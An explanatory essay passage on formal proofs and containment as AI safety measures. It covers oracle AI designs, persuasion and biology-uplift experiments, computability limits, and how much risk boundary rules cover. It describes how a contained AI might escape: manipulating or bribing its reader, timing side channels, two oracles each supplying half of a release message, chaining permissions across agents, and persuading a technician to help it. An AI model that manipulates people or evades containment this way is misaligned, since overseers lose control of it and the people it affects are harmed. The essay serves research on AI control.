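which never changes. Since mv²/2 can't be negative, the weight can never be further than √(2E/k) from its resting point, however long it moves. Nobody has to calculate its path. The seL4 proofs use invariants in much the same way. But nobody has found a comparable quantity that stays constant while a person is healthy, so the reply shows only that simulation isn't always necessary.

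Even a complete theory of physics would not be enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that toxicity depends partly on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physics. Scientists have to infer those facts from data, and the uncertainty in their inferences becomes part of the guarantee.

### Bridges and hostile designers

A broader objection is that proofs apply to symbols, while people want safety in the physical world. Critics cite the spacecraft that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal methods to check that its software would not fail because of certain bugs, but this proved nothing about whether its parachute would open.

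Omohundro answered with the example of bridge design. Engineers have equations, tables of material strengths and design rules, and they know roughly when each applies. They could write the rules in a proof assistant, and software could then prove that a new design follows them. Anyone could check the proof without trusting the designer. As a reason for optimism, Dalrymple and colleagues note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but better theory later reduced the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade.

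Bridges show that imperfect models can support a high degree of safety. But one critic pointed out that engineering rules work partly because the people who use them want the bridge to stand. A designer who wanted it to fall could search for a design that obeyed every rule and still had a fatal weakness. Omohundro agreed that present rules would probably not withstand powerful adversaries, and concluded that engineers need much stricter ones.

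This remains the most serious objection to proposals in which an untrusted AI system produces both a design and its proof. The system's search can exploit whatever the rules leave out, as in Vempaty and colleagues' example of the program that returned zero. An approved list of sequences is less vulnerable to this, because the AI system can optimise only its attempts to persuade the board.

Critics also ask how anyone could know that the physical machine matches the one described in the proof. A factory might have installed a different chip, or somebody might have added a hidden circuit. Omohundro would answer this with tamper sensors and a verifiable record of each part's manufacture and maintenance. Such records would help, but inspectors would still have to check that the records matched the parts, so the trusted base would include the factory and the inspectors as well as the hardware.

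In 2024, some critics also doubted that AI would help much before superintelligence arrived. They expected it to be useful for finding proofs but saw little evidence that it could supply the models and measurements. They were right about proofs, and the rest of their objection still holds, because making proofs easier to find doesn't help anyone predict how a new molecule will affect the liver.

### Whether the world model only moves the problem

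*Formal Verification is Overrated* also suggests that researchers work directly on threat modelling, since somebody has to show that the world model matches reality anyway. Threat modelling means listing what could go wrong and asking why it would or wouldn't happen.

Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated the complaint that the world is too complicated to model. They observe that every approach to AI safety relies on beliefs about the world that might be wrong, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. They are right, so critics can't reject world models merely for having assumptions. But threat modelling also makes assumptions explicit, usually with much less work. A formal model is worth the extra work when the deductions from it are too long or intricate for people to check by eye, as they might be for a power grid. It adds less when almost all the doubt concerns a single premise,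 such as whether a molecule is toxic.

They also argue that an AI system could seriously endanger humanity only if it could make complicated plans and carry them out reliably. That would require an accurate picture of the world, so if such systems are possible, sufficiently accurate world models should be too.

A verifier needs a more complete model of the world than an attacker does. An AI system could carry out a harmful plan with a model that was accurate only for that plan, but a verifier would need a model that was accurate for every plan the system might choose. The argument gives some reason to expect AI systems to become good at modelling the world, and people could use those systems to build better world models. But it doesn't show that those models would be complete enough to guarantee safety.

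### A formal definition of harm

Even a perfect world model would only predict what happens, so the specification would still have to define which outcomes count as harm. In an appendix, Dalrymple and colleagues sketch a definition similar to one Beckers and colleagues proposed in 2022. The definition uses a causal model, which is a set of variables with equations for how each depends on others. To find out what would have happened if a doctor had given a different drug, one changes the value of the variable "drug" and recalculates everything that depends on it.

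The definition adds two things to the causal model. Every outcome o has a utility u(o) between 0 and 1, where 1 is best. There is also a default utility d, which represents what is normal or expected in the situation. Suppose the variable X actually had the value x and the outcome was o. Then X = x caused harm if there is an alternative value x′, with outcome o′, such that:

- u(o) < d;
- if X had been x′, the outcome would have been o′ instead of o;
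- u(o) < u(o′).

The second condition is a simplified test of causation, and Dalrymple and colleagues note that the full definition is more complicated.

Suppose a patient has a serious infection, and a doctor can choose between two drugs or give no treatment.

| Choice | Outcome | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Drug A | The patient recovers but loses some hearing | 0.6 |
| Drug B | The patient recovers fully | 1 |
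| No treatment | The patient dies | 0 |

The doctor gives drug A, so the actual utility is 0.6. Drug B would have led to a better outcome, so the last two conditions hold, and whether the doctor harmed the patient depends on d. If most hospitals use drug B, the patient could argue that full recovery is normal and that d should be 1. The doctor would then have harmed the patient, because 0.6 is less than 1. If drug B is new and most hospitals still use drug A, the hospital could argue that d should be 0.6. The doctor would then have done no harm, because the actual utility is not below d.

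Without the default, anybody who failed to do a favour would count as causing harm. A stranger who walks past without giving a man £100 leaves him worse off than if she had given it, but few people would say she harmed him. With the default, the definition doesn't count this as harm, because not receiving £100 from strangers is normal.

The definition therefore gives an exact formula for "worse off because it ran", which the dose program example lacked. It identifies the argument between the patient and the hospital as one about the value of d, but does not settle it. Dalrymple and colleagues say that criteria for acceptable risk should ideally come from collective deliberation. They call their definition a starting point and say that putting it into a complex world model would be, "to put it mildly, a challenge".

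### What a definition leaves out

A specification can protect only what appears in the model. Suppose the hospital's engineers include patients' survival in the model but forget their hearing. Drugs A and B would then both have a utility of 1. If drug A is cheaper, a system that minimises costs subject to the rule against harm will always choose it. Every patient it treats will lose some hearing, even though the proof that the system never causes harm, as the specification defines it, will be valid.

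The engineers can add hearing once somebody notices the problem, but they can't be sure nothing else is missing. Dalrymple and colleagues also acknowledge that harm is a vague term. Their level 7 specification would encode everything people might want in all contexts. It is best understood as the end of a scale, since nobody has a method for writing one or for recognising that it is finished.

They suggest several ways to reduce the damage from an incomplete specification. Engineers can use several definitions at once and accept only actions that satisfy them all. They can also choose specifications that a system can satisfy completely, such as keeping a risk below a limit. A system can stop once it meets that limit, whereas one that must maximize a score always has an incentive to keep searching for loopholes. AI systems could also look for cases in which two proposed definitions give different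 answers. Such a search might have found the case of the patient with hearing loss before the hospital used the rule, if one of the definitions had mentioned hearing.

Applying the definition to the synthesis machine raises further problems. The test compares what happened when the machine made a sequence with what would have happened if it had refused. Suppose the customer used the product to hurt somebody, but would otherwise have bought it from another laboratory. The outcome would have been the same either way, so under the simplified test the machine caused no harm. The other laboratory could say the same about its own machine. A fuller definition of causation might avoid this result, but engineers would have to choose it with such cases in mind.

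The outcome also has to cover everyone the product affects. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a modeller can always combine many outcomes into a single variable with a single utility. But suppose a sequence leads to a vaccine that saves 10,000 people and gives ten others a serious illness. To assign that outcome a number between 0 and 1, somebody has to decide how much the ten illnesses count against the 10,000 lives. If the number is above the default, the outcome counts as harmless under the definition, even though the ten people who fell ill could reasonably say they were harmed.

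## An isolated system that only answers questions

Some researchers have proposed AI systems that release only text. Suppose a hospital keeps one in a locked room, on a computer with no network connection, and gives it no tools. A doctor types a question and reads the answer on the screen, and that text is the system's only permitted output. Suppose also that the isolation is perfect, so every containment property the hospital could want holds.

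In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) called an AI that acts only by answering questions an Oracle AI. They worried that an AI far more intelligent than people could direct the future according to flawed goals. Nobody knew how to rule this out in general, so they examined the narrower case of an Oracle AI and found that even this presents considerable difficulties.

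Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, point out that a perfectly isolated oracle can still deceive, bribe or blackmail the person who reads its answers. They model the oracle as making a single choice between the ordinary answers o₁, o₂, …, oₙ and an answer e that eventually leads somebody to release it. In the worst case, which they assume, e exists and release brings the oracle the highest possible reward. An oracle that maximises its reward will then always choose e. They offer two designs that avoid this.

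### Predictions that nobody reads

The first design, the counterfactual oracle, earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer. Suppose the hospital asks how many flu patients it will have next month. Let F be the true number and o the oracle's prediction. Occasionally, at random, the machine hides the prediction from everyone. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this event an erasure, E. An automatic system then waits until the month is over, compares o with F and rewards the oracle for accuracy. The rest of the time, the machine gives the oracle a reward of zero and switches it off before the staff see the prediction. The reward is

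R = I × S(F, o),

where I is 1 if an erasure happens and 0 otherwise, and S is a scoring rule such as −(F − o)². The average of this score is highest when o equals the expected value of F given E. The oracle therefore does best by predicting what will happen if nobody reads its prediction. It gains nothing by writing a message that would persuade a reader to release it, because it earns a reward only when it has no readers.

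This also helps with predictions that change what they predict. If the oracle predicts 200 flu patients, the hospital may vaccinate more people and end up with 80, but the 200 is what it wanted to know about. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that an oracle built to give the answer most likely to come true may word its answer as a self-fulfilling prophecy, whereas people who ask about risks want predictions that lead them to prevent the predicted harm.

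Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design by training a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people read a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the prediction. For example, a company that would have made 6 made 7.8 if people read a prediction of 6. The network's error fell to zero when nobody read its predictions, but its predictions stayed wrong when people did read them, as its designers intended.

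The design works only for questions whose answers an automatic system can score. If a doctor asks whether a treatment will work, the hospital has to test the treatment whenever the answer is erased, or the oracle has no reason to answer well. The argument also assumes that the oracle cares only about this reward. The design removes only the motive to manipulate readers, so an honest and accurate answer could still help somebody do harm.

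### A short list of answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, restricts what the oracle can say. The designers write a list of permitted answers that leaves out anything that might lead to the oracle's release. In the extreme case, the list contains only "yes" and "no". If the designers want general answers, they can estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and permit only shorter answers.

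The size of this channel has an exact formula. If L contains k answers and the oracle gives answer i with probability pᵢ, the average information in one answer is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + … + pₖ log₂ pₖ) ≤ log₂ k bits.

The two sides are equal when all k answers are equally likely. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, a choice from 32 answers carries at most five, and n choices from L carry at most n × log₂ k bits. An engineer could prove that the display shows only answers from L, so the limit is a containment property.

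The count of possible messages has to include every difference the reader can see. If the oracle can also choose which second of a minute its answer appears in, it has 120 possible messages instead of two, and each answer can carry almost seven bits. The assumption of perfect isolation excludes this, but a real hospital would have to prevent it by releasing every answer at a fixed time. Timing is one of the covert channels in Lampson's confinement problem.

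Answers that are safe separately may also be dangerous together. Armstrong and O'Rourke imagine designers who are confident that any five-bit message is safe but need to choose among 1,024 possibilities, which takes ten bits. They ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the rest. Nobody has checked the 1,024 combinations, and if both oracles would gain from release, each could supply half of a message that leads to it. The designers can prevent this by checking the first half and rewarding the first oracle for it before they consult the second, but only if they can check the first half by itself. For the same reason, each oracle's reward must depend only on its next answer.

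### Why bits do not measure harm

A limit on bits prevents harms that require a lot of information. Suppose the oracle is a model with a billion weights, each stored in 16 bits, and the hospital worries that it might leak a copy of itself. At ten bits a day, leaking the copy would take more than four million years.

Other harms need very little information. Suppose a doctor asks whether a child can safely have penicillin. The child is allergic, but the oracle answers "yes", and the child dies. That answer carried one bit. A 3,000-word history of the hospital is more than 100,000 bits at eight bits a character and would probably hurt nobody. The officers who met about the missile alarm at Thule also needed only one bit to tell them whether the missiles were real.

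The same bit can also be harmless or fatal depending on the question. "Yes" kills the child if the doctor asked whether penicillin was safe, but saves the child if the doctor asked about an allergy. The formula for channel size depends only on k and the probabilities of the answers, not on the question, whether the answer is true, or what the reader does next. Shortening the list of allowed answers doesn't help, because the doctor needs both "yes" and "no".

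Armstrong and O'Rourke's model leaves out this kind of harm because escape is the only bad outcome in it. The wrong answer about penicillin would not free the oracle, so it counts as an ordinary output. This is reasonable for their problem of stopping a superintelligent system from getting free, but it gives "safe" a narrower meaning than the word has for the child's parents.

A short answer can have a large influence, as one of their own examples shows. They suggest that a low-bandwidth oracle could choose which of several research projects is most likely to succeed. People would fund the oracle's choice and another project picked at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice did than the random one. With eight projects, the answer carries three bits, but it may decide what a team of scientists studies for years.

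### The reader as actuator

Max von Hippel, a co-founder of a formal methods company, favours using proofs to box AI systems, but he lists the limits of this approach in *The Scalable Formal Oversight Research Program*. One limit involves actuators, the parts of a machine that act on its surroundings, such as motors. If somebody has boxed a hostile superintelligence and can't work out which actuator it is using to get out, von Hippel tells them, "you are probably the actuator". He says his approach doesn't solve this problem.

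He adds that code could satisfy every property its users thought to specify and still be dangerous, perhaps in a way that nobody can specify formally. His example is psychologically harmful information that spreads from person to person. He also worries about AI systems that do research, because influential research can steer a society even if the system that produced it stays isolated.

In *Proofs, Not Prayers*, von Hippel says that the approach covers only what people can prove or disprove, so it won't stop a model from teaching someone to make a chemical weapon. An engineer could prove that the hospital's oracle never displays anything on a list of forbidden phrases. But a lesson on making the weapon could use different words, and much of its chemistry might also appear in a course for pharmacists. Von Hippel still thinks proofs are worth pursuing because they solve some problems and he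 knows of nothing better for those.

How much an answer persuades or teaches someone depends on the reader, and nobody has equations that predict how a reader will respond the way equations predict how a car will brake. Researchers therefore measure these effects by experiment.

### Experiments on persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of AI systems with expert human persuaders. It reports four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to be persuaded. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated the proposal again. Software chose at random whether the persuader was a person or an AI system, and participants were not told which. A control group chatted with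 an AI system about something unrelated to politics.

The best human persuaders could win £1,000. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics and received about eight hours' pay to research them. The table shows how far each group moved opinions compared with the control group, and how much further the AI systems moved them.

| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
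|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

During coaching, 43 of the debaters could practise against the AI system that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The coaching produced no statistically significant improvement.

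The researchers also tested limits on the length and speed of the AI systems' messages. The systems normally wrote 294 words per message and answered almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the systems had to write messages of roughly human length at human speed, their lead over the coached debaters disappeared. A containment rule can therefore reduce a harm that it doesn't mention. But the restricted systems still moved opinions about as much as some of the best debaters in the world, so the rule left most of the effect in place. Because the experiment changed length and speed together, it can't show how much each contributed.

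The restriction probably worked by reducing how many factual claims the AI systems could make. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without it and 12 with it. Across all the groups, human and AI, the number of claims predicted persuasion well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also bad at spotting falsehoods, since the share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation with whether they felt their partner had made things up. Their difficulty matters for the hospital's oracle, and for agents that write misleading summaries, because the reader is the last person who can catch a false answer.

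In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a canvasser from a firm that used to raise money for the charity. Compared with the control group, Claude increased the average gift by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence.

Most of these effects faded. The researchers contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy. Among the 2,782 who answered, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. Neither the AI system nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

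The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers, and the largest sum at stake was £1, so the results may not carry over to a doctor who consults the same system every day. The effects of repeated conversations might add up, or the doctor might learn to distrust the system. The researchers also instructed the AI systems to persuade, which a hospital wouldn't do. The newest models in the experiments date from early 2026, and the results set no upper limit on how persuasive later ones could be. Even for the models tested, the figures are averages over the messages they wrote, and no number of conversations could show that a model is unable to write a far more persuasive message than any in the sample.

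### A trial with novices in a laboratory

A different question is whether a person who reads dangerous answers can carry them out. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) tested this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. The study randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet without AI tools and 77 to use the internet with leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous answers.

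The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They worked alone on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence, although the trial used a harmless stand-in. The instructions gave them goals but no methods, and they had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

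The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 participants with AI models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference well within what chance would produce. More of those with AI models succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), but this difference fell just short of statistical significance. They also got further on average, with a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which suggests that some laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching than by reading.

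This is weak evidence that the models gave no help, because so few people in either group succeeded. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI models and 40.4% with them. At the rates they observed, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A later analysis that pooled all five tasks estimated that the models multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so they could have hindered people slightly or helped them a lot.

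Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate. The trial tested novices, so it doesn't show what a trained biologist could do with the same models. It also left out some obstacles a real attacker would face, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. It can't show what later models would do, either. OpenAI and Anthropic both released new models during the trial, and the researchers gave them to the participants partway through. Researchers would have to measure the effect on readers again after each release.

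### The computability objection

Another argument is that no amount of research could produce a general test for harm. In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) base it on the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide this correctly in every case.

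Suppose somebody had written a program Harm(R, D) that always finishes and correctly reports whether running program R on input D will harm people. Take any program T and input I, and build a new program:

```
HaltHarm(T, I):
    run T on I
    harm somebody
```

Running T harms nobody by itself, because T is isolated from the outside world. HaltHarm gets to its second line only if T stops. It therefore harms somebody if and only if T stops on I, and

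Harm(HaltHarm, (T, I)) = true ⇔ T stops on I.

So Harm could be used to solve the halting problem for every T and I. Turing proved that this is impossible, so Harm cannot exist.

The proof depends very little on what the second line does. If that line were "open a network connection", the same steps would show that no program can decide in every case whether another will open a connection. In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice proved a general theorem that covers every property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack. The argument therefore applies to containment properties as much as to harm. It also assumes a definition of harm. In Alfonseca and colleagues' pseudocode, the whole task of recognising harm is a single line that checks whether R(D) "is harmful to humans".

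They extend the proof from programs in general to superintelligence by assuming that a superintelligent system could run any program, so that predicting what it will do means predicting what every program will do. *On Controllability of AI* (2020), which is itself pessimistic about confining AI systems, notes that the proof applies only to arbitrary programs.

### Refusing programs without a proof

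The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, a research centre at Cambridge, made that its main point in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). The response observes that no procedure can settle every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras's theorem still has a proof. Similarly, engineers don't need a test that works for all programs. They can write a particular program so that it is easy to verify, and they can build an AI system that doesn't run arbitrary code.

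This suggests a rule for the hospital. Let φ be the property it wants and π a proof supplied with the program R:

run(R) ⇒ π is a valid proof that R satisfies φ.

Checking a proof always finishes, so the halting problem doesn't prevent the check. Some programs that satisfy φ will have no proof, and the hospital will refuse them. Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that any practical test for harm must have some rate of error, however small. Under this rule, if the checker and the assumptions are sound, the only errors are refusals of programs that satisfy φ.

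Alfonseca and colleagues considered restricting the programs but rejected the idea. They argue that formal verification works only for narrow classes of programs and inputs, but a system that could help with epidemics or poverty would need a full programming language and information about the state of the world.

This objection is weak for containment properties, because the hospital can restrict a program's surroundings instead of the program, so nobody has to decide what T will do. The seL4 proofs hold for any code in a partition. A WebAssembly module with no imports can't open a network connection, which rules out the version of HaltHarm that opens one on its second line. If T would otherwise run forever, the runtime stops it when its fuel runs out.

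Harm is different because the hospital can't remove "harm somebody" from the oracle's instructions. The oracle can act only by displaying text, and some texts harm some readers. To apply the rule directly, the hospital would need a formula φ for "nobody comes to harm" and a world model that included the doctor and the patient. Without them, no program could come with the required proof, and the hospital would have to refuse every oracle. It could instead choose a φ it knows how to write, such as "displays only yes or no", but the oracle could still give the wrong answer about penicillin.

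CSER acknowledges that a program's consequences may be very hard to predict in practice, even when no theorem rules out predicting them. Its example of a predictable program prints "I am not dangerous" and stops. Anyone can prove what that program will print, but the consequences depend on where the message appears. If a technician left it on the screen of a faulty X-ray machine, a nurse might believe the machine was safe.

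## How much of the danger containment covers

Moon and Varshney excluded lies and manipulation from their guarantee for PocketFlow, and argued that the most serious dangers from AI require an action at the boundary. If they are right, a proof about the boundary could prevent most catastrophes, but a hospital's patients would still need other protection against false letters and bad advice.

### The boundary argument

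Anyone who steals an AI model has to move its weights off the owner's computers. An agent can sabotage a hospital's backups only by changing or deleting files, and it can make an unauthorized payment only by sending a request to a bank. Each of these harms involves an event that a machine can recognise. Let H mean that a certain harm happens, and B that the program does something its boundary rules forbid. The argument for relying on containment has two premises:

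1. H ⇒ B.
2. B never happens, whatever the model does.

It follows that H never happens, and nobody has to work out what the model intends.

This matters because intentions may be hard to check. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Security Priorities* that agents may become so numerous and fast that people can watch only a small fraction of what they do. An agent might act against its operator because training gave it the wrong objectives, or because somebody tampered with its training data. A proof of the second premise covers both cases.

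Gekker and colleagues propose, among other projects, a verified limit on how much data an agent or a machine can upload. Like the limit on an oracle's answers, it would make copying out a large model very slow. A limit on bytes works however a thief disguises the data, whereas a filter that looks for stolen weights could miss them if they are encrypted.

OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in 2026 that their agents had reached outside systems from environments thought to be isolated. Stronger boundaries therefore seem worthwhile, even if AI systems also need other safeguards.

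seL4's proofs and the red-team tests on the helicopter suggest that engineers can make the second premise nearly true, provided the trusted base holds. The first premise is harder to defend.

### Harm through permitted actions

For unauthorized payments, the first premise is true by definition, because a payment the rules allow is authorized. But a hospital wants to avoid losing money, and payments within the rules may still lose it money. Suppose its agent may pay approved suppliers up to £5,000 per invoice. One of them delivers 40 boxes of gloves but bills £4,800 for 400, and the agent pays the invoice without breaking a rule.

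Sabotage has the same ambiguity. An agent that maintains the hospital's software must be able to change code. A rule can stop it from touching the backups, but adding a subtle fault to the program that schedules operations uses a permission it needs for its job. Proofs about the scheduling program could catch some of these faults if someone has specified what a good schedule is.

A thief may be able to copy a model without taking its weights, so containment has limits even against weight theft, which looks like the clearest case for it. Gekker and colleagues discuss a "secure weight module", a tamper-resistant device that would hold a model's weights, run the model and release only its answers. They warn that an attacker could still ask the model many questions and train another model to imitate the answers, a technique known as distillation. If this works well enough, the attacker gets a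 functionally equivalent model without the weights leaving the device. Gekker and colleagues describe this as an open problem for many uses of AI.

The owner of such a model may want both of these to be true:

- the weights never leave the device;
- nobody else obtains a model that can do the same things.

The first is a containment property. The second depends on what outsiders can learn from the answers the company sells, so it is a consequence property. Limiting how many questions each customer can ask would slow distillation, but a thief could open more accounts.

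### Steps that add up

Rules that check each action separately can miss harm that builds up over several actions. Suppose a manager has to approve any payment above £1,000. The hospital's agent makes 40 payments of £900 to the same supplier, and £36,000 leaves the account without anyone's approval. A better rule limits the total. If x₁, x₂, …, xₙ are the payments so far this month and L is the limit, the rule is

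x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ ≤ L.

This is a safety property in Alpern and Schneider's sense, because any violation happens at a specific payment. The framework only has to store one number to enforce it. Containment can therefore handle a sequence of actions when somebody has foreseen their combined effect.

In *The Scalable Formal Oversight Research Program*, von Hippel borrows the idea of a "weird machine" from security research, in which features that seem harmless by themselves combine into a computer that nobody meant to build. An agent might have one tool that fetches a web page, another that displays a manual and a third that prints a file, and together they might let it do much more than whoever approved them expected. Von Hippel wants a way to tell when an agent's permissions cross some threshold, such as the ability to communicate with other agents. No program can answer such questions in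 every case, but he hopes AI provers could answer many of them for particular sets of tools.

Permissions can also combine across agents. Suppose one hospital agent may read patients' records and write to a shared folder, and another may read that folder and email people outside the hospital. Each agent's permissions are reasonable, but together they create a route from the records to people outside the hospital. If the engineers have listed every connection, software can search for such routes before either agent starts work. Gekker and colleagues propose a more permissive, verified mechanism that lets agents share resources but limits how quickly information can pass between them.

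Asking one agent to approve another's actions is a weaker remedy. Gekker and colleagues note that requiring two people to approve something works because people know different things and make fairly independent mistakes. Two agents trained on similar data may share blind spots, and one misleading document might fool both.

### Owners who widen the interface

The argument also depends on the boundary staying where the engineers put it. Suppose a hospital's agent can send only standard letters, so it cannot cancel an operation by mistake. A rival product writes letters freely and saves the staff ten hours a week. The hospital's managers may then ask for the same feature, and later for a shell so that the agent can fix its own errors. At each stage, engineers can prove that the agent obeys the current policy, but that policy forbids less than the previous one did.

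Gekker and colleagues say that any security measure has to accommodate this pressure. They expect organisations to use agents extensively, so they say that verified systems must not be so restrictive that they prevent productive work. They also warn that organisations will bypass a permission system that relies on human approval if it takes too much of the reviewers' time. This is sensible advice, but it means that commercial needs will partly determine how much a boundary protects.

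Some people propose building "tool AI", which answers questions and takes no actions. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains Hypothesis and gave the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, says somebody could quickly remove that restriction by asking the tool for the best next action, written as commands for a robot, and running the reply in a loop. He calls the proposal "basically unstable" because that loop is the only general difference between a tool and an agent.

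The loop would have to run somewhere, so a verified framework could check each command before it reached the robot, provided the person who writes the loop uses the framework. A hospital can require this in its own building but not elsewhere.

Tegmark and Omohundro's meta-contracts, which control who may amend a rule, could make it harder for an owner to widen an interface quietly. But the owner, or a government with power over the owner, would first have to agree to install them.

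### People who release or misuse the system

A proof about a boundary applies only to the machine that enforces it, so it does not cover copies of the model that run elsewhere. If a company publishes its model's weights, other people can run the model on computers with no verified kernel and no rules. Publishing the weights does not break the company's boundary, because the company owns them and is free to release them. A rule could require several officers to sign before the weights are released, but it wouldn't help if all of them wanted to publish.

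An authorised user can also cause harm without the agent reading a forbidden file or calling a forbidden tool. Suppose a hospital clerk who is allowed to use the letter-writing agent asks it for a convincing letter that appears to come from a bank, then prints it and posts it to elderly patients. Lampson's confinement problem was about protecting a customer from somebody else's program, but here the customer causes the harm, and the people who need protection are patients who don't use the system.

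Containment can still make misuse harder. Gekker and colleagues recommend giving each agent a temporary identity with permissions for a single task, instead of all the permissions of the person who started it. A thief who took over the clerk's agent could then reach only the files for that task. The log would also tie each action to a task, making it easier to find out who had asked for the letter.

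### An illustrative calculation

To see what these exceptions imply, suppose an AI system has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe over some period, made up of a 6% chance of doing so by crossing a technical boundary and a 4% chance of doing so through channels that the rules permit. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. Assume also that no catastrophe needs both routes, so the two chances can be added.

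Let b be the risk from boundary routes, c the risk from permitted channels and k the factor by which containment reduces b. The remaining risk is

b/k + c.

If containment reduces the boundary risk a hundredfold, the total risk falls from 10% to 6%/100 + 4% = 4.06%, which removes more than half the danger. Almost all of the remaining risk comes from the permitted channels, so better proofs would barely reduce it. Even a thousandfold reduction in the boundary risk would leave 4.006%. Cutting the boundary risk a hundredfold and also halving the risk from permitted channels would leave 2.06%.

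The value of containment depends mostly on the split between b and c:

| Risk from boundary routes | Risk from permitted channels | Total before | Total after a hundredfold cut in boundary risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 1% | 10% | 1.09% |
| 6% | 4% | 10% | 4.06% |
| 2% | 8% | 10% | 8.02% |

The hundredfold figure is optimistic. Suppose a tenth of the boundary risk comes from things the proof leaves out, such as side channels and faulty hardware. Even if the proof reduces the rest a hundredfold, the remaining boundary risk is 0.6% + 0.054%, or about 0.65%, which is only about a ninefold reduction. The total risk would then be about 4.65%.

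The two kinds of risk also affect each other. A thief who can't copy the weights may turn to distillation, and a capable agent that can't break out may try to persuade someone to let it out. If a quarter of the blocked risk moved to permitted channels, the total in the main example would be about 5.5% instead of 4.06%. But some plans begin with a permitted action and need a forbidden one later. An agent might persuade a technician to help it, then need to copy files that the technician has no right to move. A boundary that blocks the copying stops the whole plan, so the calculation overstates the remaining risk if many catastrophes follow that pattern.

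### What would change the split

How much of the danger containment covers depends on the deployment. An agent that runs a laboratory's robots can do much of its harm through specific commands, which rules can restrict. A system that advises a minister on a crisis acts almost entirely through text, so most of its danger lies in what it is permitted to write. Giving agents more tools increases the risk from forbidden actions if the tools are easy to abuse, and the risk from permitted actions if the work requires them.

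Engineers can replace some consequence properties with containment properties. If a system sends standard letters instead of free text, a rule can forbid false cancellations. Similarly, a rule about following distance can guard against rear-end collisions. Each such change makes proof more valuable, but it requires someone who understands the particular harm.

Evidence about people would also shift the estimate. The figure for permitted channels should go up if the persuasive effects that Hackenburg and colleagues measured turn out to last longer in daily use, and down if readers learn to check what AI systems tell them. Classifying past incidents by route would help too, but a count could make containment look more complete than it is. Incidents with a broken boundary leave logs, whereas harm from bad advice may look like an ordinary mistake by the person who took it.

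### Proofs as one layer

Quinn Dougherty, who writes a newsletter on this field and has worked with von Hippel, treats proofs as one slice in a stack of Swiss cheese, where each slice has holes and the hope is that no hole runs all the way through. He doesn't claim that proofs alone could make AI safe. A proof closes only the gap between a specification and its implementation, so the system still needs other defences.

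Dougherty would use proofs on the software around AI systems and on infrastructure that everyone depends on, rather than on human values or neural networks themselves. He thinks any specification of human values would be too poor to hold up under heavy optimisation, and he has given up on proofs about neural networks because even a study of very small ones suggested that the work would be impractical for large ones. If a model escaped, a well-defended power grid would make it harder for the model to seize control, which would give people time to respond. He thinks an arbitrarily powerful system could probably still get out through a side channel, but he is betting that AI systems will become extremely good at writing proofs before they become that powerful.

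Von Hippel's programme of "scalable formal oversight" is based on similar reasoning. He claims as one advantage that the method applies to the box regardless of what is inside, so it still works if nobody finds a way to give AI systems the right goals. He also acknowledges that a superintelligent system might attack the proof checker itself, so he and Dougherty have been testing the proof assistant Lean with unusual inputs to look for a "proof" of something false. He says that writing specifications is extremely difficult even for experts, that nobody is close to having adequate tools for it, and that the programme probably can't succeed without them.

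One reader of von Hippel's post asked whether the research might backfire by making possibly misaligned agents better at programming. Von Hippel replied that he shared the concern. He expects AI systems to become superhuman at software engineering soon in any case and would rather have formal methods ready when they do, but he admitted that he might be disastrously wrong. A fuller answer would depend on whether better provers help defenders more than they help agents, and neither he nor the reader had evidence on that.

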